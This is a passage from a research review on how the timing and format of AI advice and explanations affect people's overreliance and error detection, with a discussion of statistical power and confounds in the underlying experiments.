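All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time. But people learned no more from the recommendation and explanation than from right/wrong feedback, even when they had answered first. They did learn when the AI gave them only the fact about avocados and left them to work out which meal to choose. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result.

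People also learned when they answered without AI and then saw the same explanation and whether they were right. So an explanation after an answer can teach people something. It may matter that they know whether they made a mistake, or that they think the explanation comes from a person rather than an AI.

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance by making people think harder about what they already know, rather than by making them combine that knowledge carefully with the AI's reasons. If they are right, answering first could protect people from wrong advice without making explanations more useful for checking it.

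Their experiments can't test that directly, because the AI was always right. They also don't show whether seeing an explanation without a recommendation would help people catch more errors. A false statement about avocados could mislead someone even if the AI never names a meal.

### Explained advice before or after a first answer

Yan gives the clearest evidence that answering first can help people resist a well-argued error. For each of 12 descriptions of classroom situations, trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. A panel of seven experts had agreed on the best combination.

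The AI's advice included a plan and a reason, in fluent professional language. GPT-4 drafted the texts, and Yan revised them so that half contained an error. In one case, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes, finished the work and participated in other ways. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, and the reason given was that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

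Yan randomly assigned 80 trainees to answer before seeing the advice and 80 to see it first. Both groups answered twice, so a second chance to think can't explain the difference between them.

| Effect of answering first | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Choosing the right plan and reason when the advice was wrong | 1.91 (1.41 to 2.59) |
| Copying both the wrong plan and the wrong reason | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.55) |
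| Choosing the right plan and reason when the advice was right | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13) |

If 40% of people recovered from wrong advice when they saw it first, an odds ratio of 1.91 would mean that about 56% recovered when they answered first. Any harm from answering first when the advice was right is less certain. If 70% of people gave the right answer when they saw right advice first, the interval for right advice would correspond to 58% to 72% doing so when they answered first. Yan rightly avoids concluding that answering first did no harm in that case.

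Half the advice was wrong, a much higher share than most people would tolerate in an adviser. With an AI that is usually right, doing even slightly worse when its advice is right could cancel out the benefit. Also, the right answers were the panel's judgements about hypothetical classrooms, so they are less certain than the carbohydrate content of a meal.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people to predict whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI that was wrong on 4 of 15 cases. Some people saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own prediction first. About half of each group also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction and highlighted them in green or red.

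People accepted more wrong predictions in the two-step workflow, where they answered first, than when they saw the prediction immediately (p = 0.001). The published coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.58, so if people accepted 50% of wrong predictions when they saw them immediately, they would accept about 61% after answering first. Spillner and colleagues summarise this as "no evidence" that two steps reduce overreliance, which understates their result.

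They suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. That is possible, but they did not test it. Everyone saw the same four errors, so the effect may also depend on something unusual about those cases.

Explanations made no detectable difference to overreliance or to the effect of answering first. They did affect how much people said they trusted the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5:

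| Average reported trust | Prediction at once | After a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With an explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Trust in the AI was slightly lower with explanations than without them when the prediction appeared immediately, but slightly higher with them when people answered first (p < 0.01 for the interaction). People who felt they knew little about university studies trusted the AI more when they saw its prediction immediately, while those who felt they knew enough trusted it more when they answered first.

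Trust correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often people agreed with the AI, and people with little knowledge of the subject relied on it about as much as everyone else.

### Delaying advice that has no explanation

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The experiments used a real face-recognition model, which judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly and gave no explanations in words.

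In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and had to request it for the other half, which they did only 26.5% of the time. Having to request it made no clear difference to overall accuracy. It made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (odds ratio 0.87, 95% interval 0.76 to 1.00). When the AI was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

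In cases the AI got wrong, people did better when they hadn't asked for its verdict. When they did ask, they were misled about as often as when the verdict appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict, but for some pairs they had to ask for a score showing how similar the AI rated the two faces. They asked for it on 20% of the pairs where the AI was wrong and 12% of those where it was right. People followed the AI less often when they had asked for the score than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide, but ask for further details when they already doubt the verdict. A similarity score gives no reasons, so the same may not hold for written explanations.

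In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it conflicted with their answer, which they could then change. The figures below are calculated from the published shares of each kind of decision.

| People's final accuracy | Verdict at once | Verdict only after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| When the AI was wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
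| Overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People who answered first caught significantly fewer of the AI's errors than people who saw its verdict at once, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to people who made the same mistake as the AI and so never saw a verdict that conflicted with their own, but that explains only part of the difference. People's first answers were right on 74.4% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. If they had kept them, they would have caught slightly more errors than people who saw the verdict at once, but they gave up about one in six of those correct answers when the AI disagreed.

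The researchers also report that answering first looks better if the shared mistakes are left out. But that comparison would favour answering first even if doing so had no effect, because it drops the cases in which people's first answers were wrong and keeps all the cases in which people saw the verdict immediately.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice may reduce overreliance but makes people reject or miss more correct advice. The first experiment gives some support for this trade-off, but the third shows nearly the reverse. Both experiments' results on wrong advice are imprecise because the advice was wrong for only three of every 40 pairs.

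In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), people tried to detect deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings faked by AI. They received advice either while they were deciding or after they had made a first judgement. The advice improved their performance, but its timing made no difference to how well they did. Timing could still have affected how often they caught errors in the advice.

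Other results are also mixed. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they answered first. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people estimated whether defendants would miss their court dates or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations.

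### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Did the advice include an explanation? | Share of advice that was wrong | Errors caught when the advice came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | Always | 25% | More |
| Yan, classrooms | Always, in words | 50% | More |
| Spillner and colleagues, students | For about half of the people | 27% | Fewer |
| Kokje and colleagues, verdict on request | No | 7.5% | No clear difference |
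| Kokje and colleagues, verdict after a conflicting answer | No | 7.5% | Fewer |

Differences in the AI's error rate can't fully explain these results. The AI was wrong about equally often in the experiments on meals and on students, but delaying its advice had opposite effects.

The harm that early advice does in each task may matter more. With the meals, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI but only 8% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong advice at once, so delaying the advice could prevent a lot of harm. With the faces, people's unaided first answers were right on 74% of the AI's errors, and they were right on 72% when they saw the wrong verdict at once, so delaying it could hardly help.

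The AI's errors in the meal experiment were also easy to see. Each plate had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest, and anyone who looked at that ingredient before seeing the advice could notice that the AI had missed it. A table of grades and family background has no such obvious clue that the AI's prediction about a student will be wrong.

The number of possible answers may matter too. If a question has only two answers, a person and an AI that both get it wrong must have chosen the same one, so the advice will seem to confirm the person's mistake. With ten ingredients, or 16 combinations of plan and reason, a person's mistake will often differ from the AI's, and the disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Delaying the advice helped in the two experiments with many options but not in those with two options. However, these experiments differ in many other ways,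 and none of them varied the number of options.

The studies also used different kinds of delay. The meal result combines waiting, answering first and asking for advice, while Yan and Spillner and colleagues tested only answering first. In the third face-matching experiment, people also knew that any verdict they saw would contradict them, which may have made them doubt their answers more.

Only Spillner and colleagues varied both the order and whether people got an explanation, and their explanations were highlighted facts rather than arguments in ordinary language. The experiments on meals and classrooms show that people can catch more errors when explained advice comes later, but they don't show whether the explanations contributed. The experiments on faces and deepfakes are evidence only about the timing of advice.

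Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, but people who ask a chatbot a question often haven't settled on an answer of their own. If answering first changes how people respond to advice, explanations could affect those users differently from the people in the studies.

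## How large an effect could these experiments have missed?

Several experiments on timing found no significant difference between the formats they compared, but that doesn't show that timing makes no difference. As Halsey explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025), a conventional significance test can give evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. For example, six heads in ten tosses is consistent with a fair coin, but also with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

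Experiments on error-catching also contain less relevant data than their size suggests, because people can catch errors only in trials where the advice is wrong. Someone who judges 20 cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time has four chances to catch an error. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of instant, delayed and on-demand reasoning, all the AI's answers seem to have been right, so participants may have had no errors to catch.

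### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose people reject 30% of wrong recommendations when the explanation appears at once, and a delay would raise that to 40%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% "power"), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. Each group must then make this many wrong-advice judgements:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6] ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

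The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups' judgements, and the last term is the square of the effect.

The formula assumes that every judgement comes from a different person. But some people are more sceptical than others, so one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2 and each person sees four wrong recommendations, the experiment needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many judgements. That is about 565 judgements per group, from about 142 people.

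| Rejection rate to detect | Independent judgements per group | People per group, with four wrong recommendations each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 50% | 90 | 37 |
| 30% → 40% | 353 | 142 |
| 30% → 35% | 1,374 | 550 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for timing. In Kim and colleagues' experiment without sources, adding an explanation changed the rejection rate by less than 5 points, and showing the explanation later may well have a smaller effect than adding it.

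Even if each person saw 20 wrong recommendations instead of four, detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 85 people per group. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each person would also have to judge 100 cases.

Testing whether timing changes discrimination takes more data, because it requires estimating four acceptance rates instead of two. Suppose the delay raises rejection of wrong advice from 30% to 40% and people accept 85% of right advice either way. Detecting the resulting change in d′ would take about 860 judgements of wrong advice and 860 of right advice in each group, even if all the judgements were independent. If the delay also lowered acceptance of right advice to 80%, the change in d′ would be much smaller, and detecting it would take over 10,000 judgements of each kind in each group.

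### What the existing experiments could detect

Sun and colleagues calculated that 48 people would give them 90% power to detect a "medium" effect, and they recruited 68. But comparing three separate groups takes many more people. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on helping people interpret AI explanations, required 53 people in each group, by its own calculation, for 80% power to detect an effect of the same size. The total of 48 probably applies to comparisons within the same person, such as sound versus flawed reasoning.

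With about 23 people per group, Sun and colleagues had roughly a 40% chance of detecting a medium effect of timing, so they could easily have missed one. Given how much acceptance varied between their participants, a medium effect would mean a gap of about 10 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the three groups, if the groups' acceptance rates were evenly spaced.

The group experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had 20 students per group and four wrong recommendations per student. With a within-person correlation of 0.2, each group's 80 judgements carry as much information as 50 independent ones. An experiment of that size has about an 18% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors caught. The share would have to rise to about 57% for the chance of detection to reach 80%.

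On the logic questions, students recovered from 36.2% of wrong recommendations with an expert's explanation and 27.5% with bare advice. Assuming the same correlation, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the explanation runs from a 9-point decrease to a 27-point increase. Expert explanations might therefore have reduced students' corrections by a third or nearly doubled them. The researchers say they did no power analysis in advance and advise readers to treat their null findings cautiously.

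Small experiments can also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 50 independent judgements per group, a difference has to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant. If the true benefit were 10 points, any experiment that detected it would show a benefit of about 19 points or more. The 20-point gain in recovery with AI explanations on the logic questions may therefore be exaggerated. Allowing for the correlation widens its interval to between 1 and 39 points.

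For psychology experiments, Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, takes 0.4 standard deviations as a sensible first guess at the smallest effect worth finding. Detecting it takes more than 50 people even when each person sees both conditions, and 100, 200 or more when researchers compare separate groups or test an interaction. AI assistance can have a much smaller effect on performance. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) gives 0.07 standard deviations as an example. Detecting a difference that small between two groups would take about 3,200 people in each.

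The number of participants needed also depends on the task, so a sample large enough for one experiment may be far too small for another. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) estimates from its own six-condition experiment that detecting differences in accuracy would take 154 people with a credit-risk dataset and 22,395 with another.

To show that timing hardly matters, researchers could use an equivalence test, one of the methods Halsey recommends. They would choose the largest difference they consider too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. If they chose 5 percentage points, and people really rejected 30% of wrong advice in both formats, they would need about 576 people per group with four wrong recommendations each. All the experiments on the timing of explanations were much smaller.

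### Planted and natural errors

Recruiting more people makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct a bias in the design. One possible source of bias is how researchers obtain the AI's mistakes. Some write the mistakes themselves, while others look for cases that a model gets wrong.

Researchers who plant errors partly determine the detection rate by choosing how large the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was 2 points off, 41% at 3 points and 55% at 4 points.

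Many researchers try to make planted errors realistic. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in medical emergencies, the wrong recommendations were about borderline treatments. For *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the researchers told GPT-4o which type of error to put into its plan for a writing task, and avoided obvious mistakes.

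Explanations can look useless when the errors are subtle, like these, and more useful than they are when the errors are blatant. The kind of error could also affect the results on timing. A pause before the explanation may be enough for people to notice a mistake they can see in the case itself, but it won't help if only the explanation reveals the mistake.

Natural errors are more realistic, but researchers have to show the same ones in every format. Cohen and colleagues didn't do this for the visual puzzles. The best control would be to collect a model's real mistakes along with its original explanations, and vary only whether and when people see the explanations.

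### How often the AI is wrong, and what users know about it

People use an AI less after they see it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram. The AI failed one, three or five times. People then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. Their bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

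This creates a problem for experiments in which a quarter or half of the advice is wrong. If one format makes the first mistake easier to see, people may become distrustful and reject more of the later advice, whether it is right or wrong. The format would then seem to help them catch later errors, even though it had mostly made them warier. Researchers can check for this by reporting d′ and analysing the first error separately. They could also randomly assign different error rates to see whether the format's effect changes.

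Many researchers don't tell participants how accurate the AI is. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* told participants only that the system could occasionally make mistakes, although 3 of the 12 recommendations in its materials were wrong. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure overreliance without making people distrust the system.

Not telling people how accurate an AI is can increase their overreliance on it. In Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues' *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts of a television game show and guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth. Advice from an AI that was right only 20% of the time made them less accurate than they were unaided, unless they knew its accuracy. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, knowing its accuracy made no difference.

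In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found the same general patterns with and without this information. Their 377 participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then revised their estimates after an AI's recommendation. Disclosing this information may matter most when the AI is much worse than people expect.

If people don't know the AI's track record, they may treat a fluent explanation as a sign of the AI's quality. Explanations would then persuade them more than they would persuade users who know how often the AI is wrong. Telling everyone the AI's true accuracy would remove this difference and be fairer to participants. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that found fault with people's decisions, and only 10 had given participants enough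 information to work out the best decision.

The figure has to be accurate for each format, though. In Cohen and colleagues' staged experiment, students read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, which was roughly the average for two models. The model that wrote the verbal explanations had solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while the model behind the heatmaps had scored 87.9% on a larger test. Students may therefore have trusted the first model too much and the second too little, which makes the comparison between verbal explanations and heatmaps less reliable.

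### Long runs of similar cases

Participants often judge 20 to 50 similar cases in a row, and they may stop checking as they get tired. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) with 47 people, who matched 50 short biographies to professions. Each block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction from the AI. Some participants did all 50 in one session, and others waited at least an hour between blocks. About half of each group also saw highlighted words as explanations.

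In the single session, the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. The time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

Splitting the task into ten short sessions didn't solve the problem. People in the short sessions accepted more wrong predictions on average, and their overreliance also rose over time if they saw explanations. It fell slightly if they didn't, but there were so few participants that this difference could easily be due to chance. Many people found the ten sessions annoying, so the researchers doubt that splitting up the task made it less tiring. People may also come to trust an AI because it is usually right, in which case overreliance would rise outside experiments too.

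If people get tired, they will probably read explanations less carefully and open fewer on-demand ones. Long experiments could therefore hide a benefit that explanations would have for someone who asks an AI one question. In experiments where each person uses several formats, the last one will look worse. Researchers can prevent that by randomising the order. They can measure fatigue by spreading the AI's errors evenly across the experiment and reporting results for early and late cases separately.

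### Pay and pressure

Pay affects whether checking is worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that accepting advice can be rational even for someone who would do better alone. In their model, people accept the AI's answer if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's own chance − (cost of effort ÷ amount at stake)

Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence and a person would give up 1 penny to avoid working it out. The last term is then about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone is better off accepting advice from an AI that is right 65% of the time.

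The researchers tested this with 180 people who identified objects in distorted pictures. With ordinary pay, people accepted the AI's answer without trying the task 50.5% of the time. With a bonus for solving the pictures on which the AI was less confident, the rate was 19.9%. People with this bonus were also more accurate on pictures where people usually beat the AI (57.3% compared with 49.9%). When every picture carried a bonus, people often chose to solve it themselves but then just entered the AI's answer.

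Low pay could therefore make explanations look less useful than they would be to someone with more at stake, but researchers seldom discuss this. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions with AI. Bonuses came up in 52, but only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results, and 8 didn't mention incentives.

Raising the stakes doesn't always help, however. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. One group saw no explanations, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw explanations written by ChatGPT. Everyone judged some reviews for a bonus of 50 cents per right answer, some with an added penalty of 80 cents per mistake, and some with a 30-second limit for earning the bonus.

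With the ordinary bonus, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations were better than those who saw none at keeping a right first answer when the AI was wrong, and at switching to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong. This is one of the few results in favour of written explanations, but the benefit disappeared under either a penalty or a time limit. With the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer on the advice, without becoming noticeably more accurate. With the time limit, they took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30.

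These results are imprecise because each person saw only four wrong recommendations under each kind of pressure. People are barely better than chance at this task, so only about two of the four would have contradicted a correct first answer. The researchers' statistical model linked the type of explanation, but not the pressure, to people's resistance to wrong advice.

Time limits could especially disadvantage delayed explanations if the clock keeps running while people wait. Researchers could avoid this by stopping the clock during the delay. They could also randomise pay separately from the explanation format to learn whether the stakes change the effect of an explanation.

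### Feedback

Giving participants feedback can bias the comparison, and so can withholding it. People who learn the right answer after each case may become warier of all the AI's advice, which could hide a difference between formats. Without feedback, explanations may look less helpful than they would be to a user who has learned to recognise the AI's mistakes.

Haduong and Smith gave people feedback on only two practice reviews, to keep their trust in the AI steady. But ten participants said they began to rely on the AI after it agreed with their first few answers. So people can still form a view of the AI without feedback, and that view may be wrong. The best control would be to give feedback to a randomly chosen half of the people in each format.

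### Extra time

A delayed explanation usually gives people more time, which can itself reduce overreliance, as Srinivasan and Thomason's results with a 10-second wait suggested. The explanation's format can also change how long people take when nobody makes them wait. Marusich and colleagues found that people responded much more slowly when they saw extremely persuasive explanations.

This bias would usually favour delay. To remove it, researchers could show one group the advice alone for 20 seconds, a second group the advice and explanation together for 20 seconds, and a third group the advice alone for 10 seconds and then the explanation for another 10. All three groups would have the same total time, but the second would have twice as long to read the explanation as the third. A fourth group could see the advice and explanation together for only 10 seconds. If the third group caught more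 errors than each of the others, extra time could not be the reason.
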